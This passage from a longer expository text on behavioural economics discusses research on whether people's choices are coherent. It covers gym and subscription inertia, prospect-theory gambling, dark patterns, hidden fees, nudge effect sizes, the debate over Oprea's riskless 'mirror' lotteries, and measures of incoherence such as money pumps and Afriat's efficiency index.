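Other sellers profit when customers mispredict their own behavior. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. At the two larger clubs, members could pay $70 to $85 a month, with automatic renewal, or buy ten visits for $100. The monthly contract was cheaper only for members who went more than seven times a month.

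Members who paid the full monthly fee went about 4.3 times a month, so each visit cost them more than $17. They paid $1,423 on average over their whole membership and would have saved $614 by buying passes instead. Eighty per cent would have been better off paying by the visit.

Members probably pay more this way largely because they overestimate how often they will go. The researchers asked 48 gym users in a shopping mall how many visits they expected to make in the next month, and the average answer was 9.5. At that rate, a $70 monthly contract works out to about $7.40 a visit. The clubs' own members averaged 4.17 visits a month. When the researchers told the same 48 people to assume five visits a month, 30 preferred the passes. The people surveyed were not members of the clubs, though, and the question was hypothetical.

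A member might also accept the extra cost of the flat fee as a means of self-control, because she will go more often if each visit is free, but this doesn't explain the inflated forecasts or why members kept paying after they had stopped going. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of her contract, which cost her $187. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that a person with accurate expectations would put off cancelling for ten days at most.

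Members on an annual contract, which expired unless they renewed it, lost nothing on average compared with buying passes. Those on the monthly contract paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time, yet were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year. Their contract wasn't dominated when they signed it, because it would have paid off if they had gone often. They lost money on average because they misjudged their own future behaviour.

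Online subscriptions work the same way. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) examines what happens when a payment card expires or goes missing and subscribers usually have to enter new details to keep a service. For ten large American services, the share of original subscribers who remained fell by about 2 percentage points in an ordinary month and 8 points a month around a card replacement. People moving their subscriptions to another card is unlikely to be the main explanation, because spending on groceries and petrol returned fully to the replacement card.

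The researchers estimated two models, because the data can't show why people fail to cancel:

- In the first, subscribers forget. On average across the services, only 18% of them make an active decision in an ordinary month, and inertia raises the sellers' revenue by 87%.
- In the second, subscribers pay attention but find cancelling a burden. Inertia then raises revenue by 120%.

Under the first model, someone who has permanently lost interest in a $15 service makes about 4.6 more payments on average, totaling $68, before she notices. She gets nothing for the money, but this differs from a money pump because each payment happens without her making a decision.

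Both revenue figures treat the group of original subscribers as fixed. Einav and colleagues cite a newspaper experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain in which fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically, so some people foresee their own inertia and don't subscribe. In his *Discussion* of the subscription paper, Strulov-Shlain concludes that much of the sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers, though he thinks it is unclear how much harm this does.

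### Gamblers who plan to stop

A casino can attract people who would refuse any one of its bets if it were offered alone. *A Model of Casino Gambling* (Barberis, 2012) showed that a person whose choices follow prospect theory may enter a casino because she can plan when to leave.

Take someone with the median parameters of 1992 and an even chance of winning or losing $10. The bet has a value to her of −4.6, so she refuses it. Now suppose she can repeat the bet as often as she likes, and plans to leave as soon as she is $10 down or $490 up. With fair bets, she has a 2% chance of reaching $490 first. Her plan is therefore a long shot, and she gives the small chance too much weight:

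0.081 × 490^0.88 − 0.915 × 2.25 × 10^0.88 = 18.9 − 15.6 = +3.3

She enters, but once she starts playing she no longer wants to follow the plan. Suppose there is time for only one more bet, and she still measures gains and losses against the money she arrived with.

| Her position | Value of leaving | Value of one more bet | Her plan | What she now prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 down | −17.1 | −14.3 | Leave | Bet |
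| $10 up | 7.6 | 5.9 | Bet | Leave |

Real traders reverse their plans in this way too. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) uses the records of 187,521 customers of an online brokerage, most of whom were betting on currency movements. Customers had to set a loss and a gain at which each position would close automatically, but they could change these limits later. Of these traders, 46% usually set the loss limit closer to the purchase price, 32% usually set the gain limit closer, and the rest usually kept the default of equal distances.

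When a position lost money, traders most often moved the loss limit further away. When it gained, they most often sold before it reached the gain limit. As a result, fewer than 40% of positions closed at a loss, but the losses were much larger than the gains.

New information could have changed the traders' minds, although half the positions lasted less than four hours. Heimer and colleagues therefore ran experiments with up to 26 fair bets of 50 cents each, with known odds. Among participants who had to set binding limits, more than 80% set a lower limit for losses than for gains, and on average the gain limit was over three times the loss limit. Participants who could decide as they went were more likely to stop after winning than after losing.

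More people started betting when they could bind themselves to a plan, which suggests that some expected to break it otherwise. But limits they could change later attracted just as many people, and most of those people then broke their plans. A broker can therefore use a stop-loss feature to steer cautious customers into risks that the feature doesn't prevent.

Breaking the plan cost the participants nothing on average, because the bets were fair. In a casino, every bet favours the house, so each bet beyond the plan adds to the customer's average loss. In both cases the extra bets may win, so a loss is not certain.

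### Sign-up screens and the law

Web designers can steer people without changing the product or its price by using "dark patterns", screen designs that push users towards choices they would otherwise avoid. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered Americans a plan to protect them from identity theft. When accepting and declining were equally easy, 11% of people took the plan. A mild design that recommended accepting and added extra steps to declining raised this to 26%. An aggressive design with more screens and forced waits raised it to 42%. If the groups were alike, about three in ten of the people shown the aggressive design took the plan only because of it.

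The US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of using such designs to enrol people in its Prime subscription without their consent, and of making it hard to cancel. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and a simple way to cancel.

The Commission relied partly on a 2010 law on recurring online charges. In 2024 it had also issued a broader "click to cancel" rule, which would have required all sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck the rule down on procedural grounds in July 2025. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. From June 2026, a 2023 directive also requires online sellers to provide a button for withdrawing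 from a contract during the cooling-off period.

These measures help people who are trying to refuse or cancel, but they do less for people who have forgotten that they are paying. Einav and colleagues suspect that forgetting is the larger problem. They estimate that requiring an active choice every six months would remove 45% to 48% of the extra revenue from inertia under either of their two models. The requirement would also inconvenience people who want to keep their subscriptions, and the estimate doesn't account for sellers changing their prices in response.

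### What competition prevents

The trader who charged the man with cyclic preferences a dollar a swap had no competitors. A second trader could win all the man's business by offering the same swaps for 50 cents, and a third could charge even less. If trading costs nothing, competition drives the fee to zero, so the man loses no money even though he may keep making the same cycle of swaps.

David Laibson and Leeat Yariv proved a general version of this result in *Safety in Markets* (2007). In their competitive economy, no series of trades leaves a person with strictly less than she started with, even if her preferences change over time and she wrongly predicts her own behaviour. She trades at market prices, so what she receives is worth as much as what she gives up. A smaller collection of the same goods is worth less than the original, so no chain of equal exchanges can lead to it.

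The theorem applies only when traders compete for every exchange at prices that everyone can see. The employees choosing health plans lacked this protection because their employer set the menu and no rival could add a better-priced plan. Even where the theorem applies, people can still make fair trades that they later regret, such as spending their retirement savings on a holiday.

Competition may fail to expose hidden fees because buyers don't take the full price into account, as Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained in *Shrouded Attributes* (2006). Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to provide. Half the guests don't think about the hotel's extra charges and pay $40 in fees, which cost the hotel nothing to collect. The other half avoid the fees by planning ahead, which takes $5 worth of time and trouble. Since the fees bring in an average of $20 per guest, competition pushes the advertised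 price down to $80.

| | Room | Fees or trouble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest who overlooks the fees | $80 | $40 | $120 |
| Guest who avoids the fees | $80 | $5 | $85 |
| Any guest at a hotel without fees | $100 | $0 | $100 |

An honest rival could charge $100 with no extra fees and warn guests about what the other hotels add. But a guest who believed the warning would do better to book the $80 room and avoid the extras, so the rival would have paid to educate another hotel's customers. Competition has removed the hotels' profit, but careless guests still pay $35 more than careful guests, whose rooms they subsidise. Gyms may work similarly, with members who stay at home helping to pay for those who come every day.

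### How much small changes achieve

Automatic renewal and hidden fees bring in money without any further decision by the customer. Changes of wording, order or timing usually have much smaller effects. The best evidence comes from nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave the options and prices essentially the same. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected 126 trials by two American nudge units, covering 23 million people. On average, the nudges increased the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals.

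DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of this difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. A small trial produces a statistically significant result only if the measured effect is large, so if journals are more likely to publish significant results, the published average will be too high. The nudge units' figure avoids this problem because it includes every trial they ran.

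Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected for publication bias in a larger collection of published studies. The average effect of nudges fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. This average combines very different methods, so it doesn't show that every nudge is useless. The disease problem, for instance, has held up in large replications that don't depend on selective publication.

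Even an effect of 1.4 percentage points can be worthwhile for a firm with many customers. Suppose a firm already plans to email an offer to a million people. If better wording persuades another 1.4% of them to accept, the firm makes 14,000 extra sales. At a profit of $10 each, rewriting the email earns it $140,000.

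## Whether the patterns are preferences or mistakes

The firm that reworded its email makes its extra $140,000 whether or not the new customers are glad they bought. To say that it exploited them, we need to know whether they would still accept the offer if they fully understood it. We need to know the same about the householder who pays $100 a year for a lower deductible that saves her $20 on average. If she knows these figures and still wants it, the insurer is selling her something she values. But if she thinks the $100 removes the deductible altogether, the insurer is profiting from her mistake.

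*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) calls a choice improvable if someone with the same information and aims, but perfect understanding and calculation, would choose differently. It avoids the word "mistake" because a shortcut can be sensible for a person who finds the full calculation too much trouble, even if someone else could choose better for her. Under this definition, an observer can't overrule a person's aims. If a man knows all the health risks of sugary drinks and still thinks they are worth it, no further fact can prove him wrong. A critic would have to show that he had overlooked or misjudged a risk, or had not picked the option he himself would rate highest.

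### Lotteries with the risk removed

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) looked for the patterns of prospect theory in tasks without risk. In one task, people saw 100 boxes, 90 holding $25 and ten empty, and stated what the set was worth to them. Under the lottery rule, they would receive the contents of one random box, which is a 90% chance of $25. Under the other rule, which Oprea calls the mirror of the lottery, they would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. Since the mirror has no risk, no attitude to risk can justify valuing it at anything other than $22.50.

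The 184 people in the main experiment still overvalued mirrors in which few boxes held money and undervalued those in which most did. They made the opposite errors with losses. The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. In one of the loss tasks, half the boxes took away $10 and the other half paid a larger sum. If the larger sum is $15, the mirror pays $2.50 for certain, so turning it down gives up free money. On average, people wanted well over $10 in the winning boxes to accept.

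People who showed the patterns strongly in lotteries also tended to show them strongly in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Most people (59%) showed them at least as strongly in mirrors as in lotteries, and only 14% showed them in lotteries alone. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake people make because lotteries are hard to value. If he is right, a buyer who pays $3.72 for a ticket worth $1 on average has probably misjudged what the ticket is worth to her, and the seller profits from her error.

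### Did people understand the mirrors?

In 2025, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data and argued that his instructions had confused participants. Participants had answered four practice questions about a lottery and four about its mirror, and 75% got at least one wrong. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that among the other 25%, the median valuations of mirrors were at or near their true worth, while the median valuations of lotteries followed prospect theory. On this analysis, the match between lottery and mirror valuations comes from the participants who made errors.

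Confusion alone can produce the fourfold pattern. Suppose an inattentive participant picks her valuations at random between $0 and $25, averaging $12.50. She will seem to overvalue a 10% chance of $25, which has an expected value of $2.50, and to undervalue a 90% chance, which has an expected value of $22.50. About 21% of Oprea's participants showed signs of such confusion by giving incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

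When people choose between two options, random answers instead pull the result towards an even split. Wu ran an experiment with this kind of choice and found that people treated lotteries and mirrors very differently.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects that the median hides most of the errors. For example, if five people value the $22.50 mirror at $22.50, $22.50, $22.50, $15 and $10, the median is right but the mean is $18.50. Among people who made no practice errors, mean valuations of mirrors still departed from the true worth in the direction prospect theory predicts in every task he analysed. The correlation between lottery and mirror valuations also remained about as strong.

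Oprea adds that the practice questions were meant to teach people, who had to correct each wrong answer before moving on. The share of people making errors on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first question to the last. Only 10% consistently answered as if the mirror were a lottery.

The means show that some people who passed the practice questions still misvalued mirrors, but they don't show why. A careless person gives middling answers to both lotteries and mirrors, which shifts both means and makes the two sets of answers correlate. Passing the questions doesn't rule out carelessness, since 12.4% of people who made no practice errors later gave incoherent valuations.

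Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that mirrors can produce these patterns but argues that this doesn't count against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the choices they described were rational, and wrote in 1979 that such departures from expected utility must lead to unacceptable consequences. They also didn't limit their ideas to risk. They based the value function partly on how people perceive brightness, loudness and temperature, so they would have expected similar patterns in riskless tasks.

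Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "preference". Oprea uses the word only for a ranking that reflects a person's welfare, whereas economists usually use it for whatever her choices reveal. Wakker defends prospect theory as a description of what people do, which is what a seller needs to know, but Wakker, too, considers the choices irrational.

### Three tests that disagree

Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of detecting choices that could be improved, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In a typical task, a person chose between $25 for certain and an 80% chance of $30, which pays $24 on average. A matching task divided both chances by five, giving a 20% chance of $25 or a 16% chance of $30. In half of the tasks with a sure amount, that amount was $1 above the gamble's average payout, and in the rest it was $1 below, so someone who cared only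 about averages would take the sure amount half the time.

In the main experiment, 999 participants took the sure amount about three-quarters of the time, a pattern economists call small-stakes risk aversion. When the chances of winning were cut, people chose the safer option about 15 percentage points less often. This is the common-ratio effect, which Kahneman and Tversky had found with larger, imaginary prizes.

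To show whether they understood the options, people filled in a table with the chance of each outcome and what it paid, and 11% of the tables were wrong. People took the sure amount 75% of the time when their table was right and 67% when it was wrong. The common-ratio effect was 15 points with a correct table and 8 with an incorrect one. Misunderstanding the chances and payments therefore can't explain the preference for the sure amount or the common-ratio effect, since both were stronger when the table was right.

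This test misses some errors, though. In riskless tasks, where one option was worth more than the other, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had filled in the table correctly. The test also missed three-quarters of the cases in which someone made inconsistent choices, such as taking a gamble over $25 but taking $23 over the same gamble. Such a person has a preference cycle if she means both answers, but she may just have found the options almost equally good.

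People rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. In choices rated below 50, they took the safe option only 43% of the time, compared with 78% in their other choices, and the common-ratio effect was reversed. If low confidence is a sign of error, people depart from the usual patterns when they make errors.

In a follow-up with 600 people, however, low confidence often had nothing to do with having chosen badly, since someone can doubt that a gamble will pay off and still think she was right to take it. For half of the risky choices that people explained, a main reason for their doubt was that the chosen option might turn out badly. For only 22%, they gave a main reason that suggested a poor decision, such as not having understood the options.

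One test is to look for the same pattern where it must be an error, which is the reasoning behind Oprea's mirrors. In Bernheim and colleagues' version, people chose between two bags of coloured tickets. Every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which could appear as a formula such as 0.8 × $30. People chose the worse bag 24% of the time, and their errors resembled both small-stakes risk aversion and the common-ratio effect. Both patterns therefore count as errors under this test, whereas under the confidence test it is an error not to show them.

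### What happens when people see that there is no risk

To find out why the riskless tasks produced these patterns, Bernheim and colleagues made it clearer that the tasks involved no risk. Some people filled in the table before each choice, and others saw a reminder in a red box. The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,200 people in a format like Oprea's, with and without a reminder. The results table shows how often people took the sure amount, or its riskless counterpart, and the size of the common-ratio effect in percentage points.

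| Version | Risky: safe option | Risky: common-ratio effect | Riskless: "safe" option | Riskless: "common-ratio effect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no help | 76% | 17 | 64% | 14 |
| Table before each choice | 74% | 15 | 55% | 6 |
| Reminder | 77% | 14 | 56% | 8 |
| Oprea's format, no reminder | 78% | 14 | 60% | 4 |
| Oprea's format, reminder | 76% | 10 | 53% | 2 |

Someone who always chose the higher amount in the riskless tasks would score 50% and 0. With help, people came much closer to these scores, but their choices between real gambles changed little.

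In the tables they filled in, people described at least one option as risky in 12% of the riskless tasks. In those tasks, they took the "safe" option 71% of the time and showed a "common-ratio effect" of 23 points, compared with 53% and 4 points in the other riskless tasks. It seems that people who mistook a riskless task for a gamble applied their usual attitude to risk. That would explain why choices in the two kinds of task matched, without implying that the choices between real gambles were mistakes.

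Oprea offers another explanation, that inattentive people use the same shortcuts in every task. If so, the patterns in risky tasks should be weaker among people who understand the instructions, but Bernheim and colleagues found them slightly stronger. In their main experiment, people who made no errors on the practice questions took the sure amount 77% of the time, compared with 71% for the others. But Oprea found somewhat stronger patterns in his own data among people who had made errors, so the question is unsettled.

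With the reminder, people still chose the worse option 27% of the time in the riskless tasks in Oprea's format, compared with 31% without it, but their errors no longer leaned much towards the "safe" option. Complexity clearly causes mistakes, as Oprea says, but these mistakes are a doubtful explanation for people's caution with real gambles. The caution could still be a mistake, because none of the three tests can show that a choice couldn't be improved.

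### Asking people which rules they accept

Another approach is to ask people whether they regard their own violations of the axioms as mistakes. Leonard Savage wrote in 1954 that he had corrected an error by reversing one of his preferences. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people also see their violations as errors.

Nielsen and Rehbeck used coloured circles to explain six rules, including transitivity, independence and respect for dominance, and offered participants the option to have each rule applied to a choice for them. For example, if someone accepted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, A would be chosen over C for them. Participants accepted the rules about 85% of the time, and 60% accepted all six. To check that people weren't simply agreeing with everything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as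 choosing C over A in the same case. Participants accepted these only about 10% of the time.

Participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. When the researchers showed people the conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices, they responded as follows:

- In 47% of cases, they changed their choices to fit the rule.
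- In 13%, they dropped the rule.
- In just over a third, they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it.

The first group evidently saw their choices as mistakes. The last group is harder to interpret, since they still said they wanted to follow a rule they had just declined to follow. In a shorter online experiment on the independence axiom, people who scored lower on a reasoning test were more likely to change their choices to fit the axiom. Some of them may have deferred to it without being persuaded, though Nielsen and Rehbeck treat this result as only suggestive.

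Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that placing sensible rules beside absurd ones had made the sensible rules look better. They left out the absurd rules and let everyone revise their choices, including people who had rejected a rule at the start. They also used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules, such as this pair:

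| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30, but Lottery 1 has a 42% chance of paying €9 and Lottery 2 only a 38% chance. Lottery 1 is therefore the better choice under the dominance rule. But someone who chooses Lottery 1 may end up in the last column with nothing, knowing she could have had €30. In the 1992 experiment that inspired this example, 42% of people chose Lottery 2.

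With these changes, acceptance of the rules ranged from about 40% to over 80%. Nearly 70% of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify clearly were deliberate, meaning that people kept their choices and did not endorse the rule in the end. For each rule except dominance, significantly more people broke it deliberately than by mistake. Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries that would tempt people to act on regret, so these percentages may not apply to ordinary choices, but the findings show that Nielsen and Rehbeck's results depend partly on how they asked their questions.

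Neither set of figures shows whether the common-ratio effect, which violates the independence axiom, is a preference or a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck's percentages combine six rules, and Herweg and colleagues tested a related rule rather than independence. According to Herweg and colleagues, Benjamin and others (2021) tested independence by showing people two presentations of the same choice side by side. On average, people revised their answers towards the axiom.

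### When a trade exploits someone

The dominated combinations are the clearest errors, since everyone who saw the combined totals in Tversky and Kahneman's study chose the better pair. If a single draw settles both gambles, even a fear of regret can't justify the worse pair. A trader who profits from someone choosing the worse pair is exploiting her failure to add the two gambles together, which she would recognize as a mistake once she saw the totals.

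Small-stakes risk aversion is harder to judge. People show it even when they understand the chances and payments, so it isn't simply a misunderstanding of the bet. But in Li and Feldman's study, twice as many participants accepted a package of 100 favourable coin tosses as accepted a single toss. Someone who refuses each toss but wants the package has a reason to reconsider. An insurer who sells her protection against each small loss separately may be exploiting her, unless she has seen how the risks add up and still wants the protection.

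The common-ratio effect also survives when people understand the options, and a person may value certainty for its own sake. If she does, a trader who swaps her 80% chance of 4,000 for a certain 3,000 helps her, even if he charges a high fee. But if he first charged her to give up her original ticket, as in the two-stage lottery, she can object to the pair of trades even if she stands by both preferences that led her to accept them.

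## Whether humans are approximately coherent

Few people satisfy every axiom in every choice, so anyone who calls humans coherent must mean that they come close. The axioms don't define "close". A shopper who once picks up the wrong tin of soup can violate them, and so can someone who decides everything by tossing a coin. To tell these two apart, economists and statisticians measure how large a person's violations are.

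### Three ways to measure the distance

Suppose a woman buys packets of coffee and tea on two days, and the prices change overnight.

| Day | Price of coffee | Price of tea | She buys | She pays | The other day's basket would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | 4 coffee, 1 tea | $9 | $6 |
| Tuesday | $1 | $2 | 1 coffee, 4 tea | $9 | $6 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and had $3 left over, so her choice suggests that she prefers Monday's basket. Her choice on Tuesday suggests the opposite. If she prefers more coffee and tea to less, no single utility function fits both choices. Her choices break the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which also rules out longer cycles of this kind. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if someone's purchases contain no such cycle, some utility function fits them all.

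Afriat's efficiency index measures how badly she has broken the rule. We pretend that she had only a fraction of her budget each day, and find the largest fraction at which her choices don't contradict each other. At two-thirds, her $9 becomes $6, exactly the price of the other basket, so we can treat her as indifferent between the two. At any larger fraction, she could have bought the other basket with money to spare. Her index is therefore 2/3, meaning that her choices are consistent only if we allow that she wasted a third of her budget. A fully consistent shopper scores 1.

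Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, instead ask how much a trader could take from her. He buys each basket on the day it costs $6, stores it, and sells it to her on the day she pays $9 for it. Over the two baskets he spends $12 and receives $18, so he keeps $6, or a third of her spending:

((9 − 6) + (9 − 6)) ÷ (9 + 9) = 1/3

The two measures can disagree. Suppose coffee costs $1.00 and tea $1.02 on Tuesday, and she buys the same baskets as before. Tuesday's basket now costs her $5.08, and Monday's would have cost $5.02. Her efficiency index rises to 0.99, because ignoring about 1% of her spending removes Tuesday's contradiction, which is enough to break the cycle. But the trader can still take $3.06 of her $14.08, or 22%, because he profits on both days. The answer also depends on how much consistency we require. *Money Pumps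 and Bounded Rationality* (2024) distinguishes two notions of the money pump, which correspond to two notions of utility maximisation.

Beliefs need a different measure, which is the sure loss they lead to divided by the amount at stake. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. He spends $1.20 and gets back $1 either way, so he is sure to lose 20 cents. We divide by the amount at stake because with tickets a hundred times as large he would lose $20, though his beliefs would be no less coherent.

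Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, do this from each side's point of view. A person's stake is the most he could lose on each bet. The man stakes $1.20 in total and loses a sixth of it. The seller has already received 60 cents for each ticket, so he stakes only 40 cents on each and makes a quarter of his stake. In *Measures of incoherence* (2002), the same researchers added a neutral viewpoint. *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed‐Level Testing* (2002) applies the rate of sure loss to scientists who test every hypothesis at the same significance level, whatever the data look like. This practice is incoherent, and the paper uses the rate to distinguish slight cases from gross ones.

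The philosopher Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that people who can't be fully coherent still benefit from getting closer, if they do it in the right way. If the man lowers both of his estimates to 55%, he loses 10 cents instead of 20. He could become fully coherent by deciding that rain is certain, but that might make his beliefs much less accurate.

With these measures, we can set out a case that humans are approximately coherent. It has four premises:

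- People's choices come close to fitting some utility function.
- Their departures from coherence cost them little.
- When a departure does cost them something, they learn to avoid it.
- The departures that remain are a reasonable price for deciding quickly.

### How closely choices fit a utility function

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) measured the efficiency index of 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, each person divided points between a blue account and a red one, knowing that the computer would pay out only one of them and that both were equally likely. The exchange rate between the accounts changed every round. At the end, the computer picked one round for each person and paid €0.25 for each point earned in it.

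The average score was 0.881. About 23% of people had no violations, and 45% scored above 0.95, the threshold the economist Hal Varian had suggested for being close enough to perfect consistency. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people choosing at random, who averaged 0.659. The average real person was about 65% of the way from random choice to perfect consistency. More than half of the real people scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated ones.

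The scores also predict household wealth. Among households with similar incomes, education and family circumstances, those where the person managing the finances scored one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more wealth. This link hardly changed when Choi and colleagues also controlled for past income and attitudes to risk. It makes it less likely that the scores reflect only how well people handled an unfamiliar screen. But it doesn't show that consistency makes people rich, since a careful person might both save more and pay more attention to an experiment.

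Echenique and colleagues studied two years of food purchases by 494 households at four supermarkets in a Midwestern American city, grouped into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 made contradictory choices at least once, though typically in only two of the 325 possible pairs of periods. A trader could have extracted about 6% of a typical household's spending in the periods that contradicted each other, or roughly $13 a month. They found no contradiction too large for coupon discounts missing from their price data to explain, although their test favors this result. In an earlier version of the paper, *Revealed Preference Tests using Supermarket Data* (2010), they described most households as close to rational.

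A comparison with random choice makes the supermarket result harder to interpret. When Echenique and colleagues divided each household's actual spending among the products at random, only three or four of the 494 simulated households contradicted themselves. Real households did so about a hundred times as often. Random spending usually passes the test because someone who splits a fixed sum at random among many products tends to buy less of those whose prices have risen, which is roughly what a coherent shopper does. Real households probably concentrate on a few brands and switch between them, which gives them more chances to contradict themselves. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence of coherence. The Dutch test is better in this respect, because its budgets cross so often that every simulated random chooser violated the axiom.

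### What a high score leaves out

A perfect score on the Dutch test shows only that some utility function fits a person's choices, and it could be a strange one. Someone who always put every point in the blue account would score 1, even when blue points cost twice as much as red ones. Suppose another person can choose 50 blue points, 100 red points or a mixture, and she takes 40 blue and 20 red. Her choice is dominated, because taking 20 blue and 40 red would give her the same chances of the same amounts and leave enough for 20 more red points. When Choi and colleagues counted such choices as violations too, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

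The test also doesn't check whether someone maximizes expected utility. Someone who followed the 1992 prospect theory formulas with a fixed reference point would score a perfect 1, because her ranking of gambles is complete and transitive, even though she violates independence.

The test also can't detect framing effects, because the options change across the 25 rounds but the graph and instructions stay the same. A person who would choose differently if the experimenters described the accounts as losses from a larger sum never sees that description. Similarly, each student in the disease problem saw only one version. To detect the inconsistency, a researcher has to describe the same options in different ways. The test can't detect narrow bracketing either, because only one round counts for payment, so there are no payoffs to add up across rounds.

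The evidence supports a limited version of the premise that humans are approximately coherent. When the options are described the same way throughout, most people's choices come fairly close to fitting a utility function. The evidence shows almost nothing about whether the same function would fit if the description changed.

### What incoherence costs

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched the research literature for evidence that people pay for their inconsistencies.

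| Kind of inconsistency | Publications found | Evidence of a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic preferences | 107 | Nobody whom a trader repeatedly exploited |
| Preference reversals | 1,036 | Four studies tested for a cost, and trading against people reduced the reversals or their cost |
| Choices that change when someone adds an irrelevant option | 200 | None |

Arkes and colleagues went through hundreds of studies on framing and found only a few negotiation exercises in which the wording could affect business students' grades. They also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples. The replies named ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues thought only one of the new ones deserved a closer look. In that study, people placed imaginary bets that treated two events together as more likely than one of them alone.

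They caution that missing evidence of costs is not evidence that there are none. Most of the preference reversal studies never tested for a cost, so they don't show whether reversals are costly. The searches also used particular terms, and some of the best evidence is outside their results. Some of Rabin and Weizsäcker's participants lost real money by judging two gambles separately. Employees who chose dominated health plans also lost money, though that study appeared after the review. The link between consistency and wealth among Dutch households also suggests a cost, though less directly.

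Arkes and colleagues doubt that coherent beliefs are more accurate, and they cite a study of the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 male academics, nearly all economists, how common the disease is and how reliable the test is. They found zero correlation between how consistent each man's estimates were with one another and how closely they matched the medical evidence. The most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. However, the men's beliefs also didn't explain which of them had taken the test. If the men weren't acting on their beliefs, the study can't show that inconsistent beliefs are harmless to people who do act on theirs.

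Coherent beliefs can be inaccurate. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, is coherent. Someone who gives a 99.9% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% chance that it doesn't is incoherent, because the two add up to 100.9%. A bookmaker could take just under 1% of the second person's stakes, but her beliefs are a far better guide to treatment. This example from Arkes and colleagues shows that a small incoherence can matter less than a large error. She could still avoid the loss to the bookmaker by lowering the 1% to 0.1%.

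They also cite a study of more than 800 people in which those who violated expected utility theory or were inconsistent over time earned more on average than the rest. But a coherent person who dislikes risk may willingly give up some average earnings for safety, as the insured homeowner did. The researchers controlled for attitudes to risk, but this only partly answers the objection, because a single measure rarely captures everything a person cares about.

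### Learning from losses

The premise that people learn rests mainly on the four studies that tested for a cost. According to Arkes and colleagues, a third of the choices in Cherry, Crocker and Shogren's experiment were reversals at first. The rate halved after three rounds in which a trader exploited the reversals, and fell below 5% after the ninth. In Chu and Chu's experiment, one group's reversals fell from 55 to one after three transactions. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien found that people learned less, with reversals becoming 39% less costly on average but no less common.

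In all of these experiments, the loss came soon after the inconsistent answers, and its cause was plain. In daily life, losses often come later and their causes are harder to see. Gym members, for instance, kept paying long after they had stopped going. Someone who accepts an offer because of its wording never finds out what she would have done under another wording, so she sees no loss to learn from. People buy a house or choose a pension only a few times, and may not see the result for decades.

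People can learn without losing money themselves, as some did from hypothetical money pumps, and they can take advice. But both require someone to notice the inconsistency and explain it. The experiments support the premise where losses are quick and visible, but they don't show whether it holds elsewhere.

### Shortcuts that suit their surroundings

Nobody has time to check all their beliefs against each other. Arkes and colleagues imagine a person who knows 150 people and holds 20 beliefs about each, for a total of 3,000 beliefs and 4,498,500 pairs. At one second per pair, checking them would take about 156 eight-hour days, not the six years that Arkes and colleagues state. But three or four beliefs can be inconsistent together even when no two of them conflict, and the number of these larger combinations grows much faster than the number of pairs.

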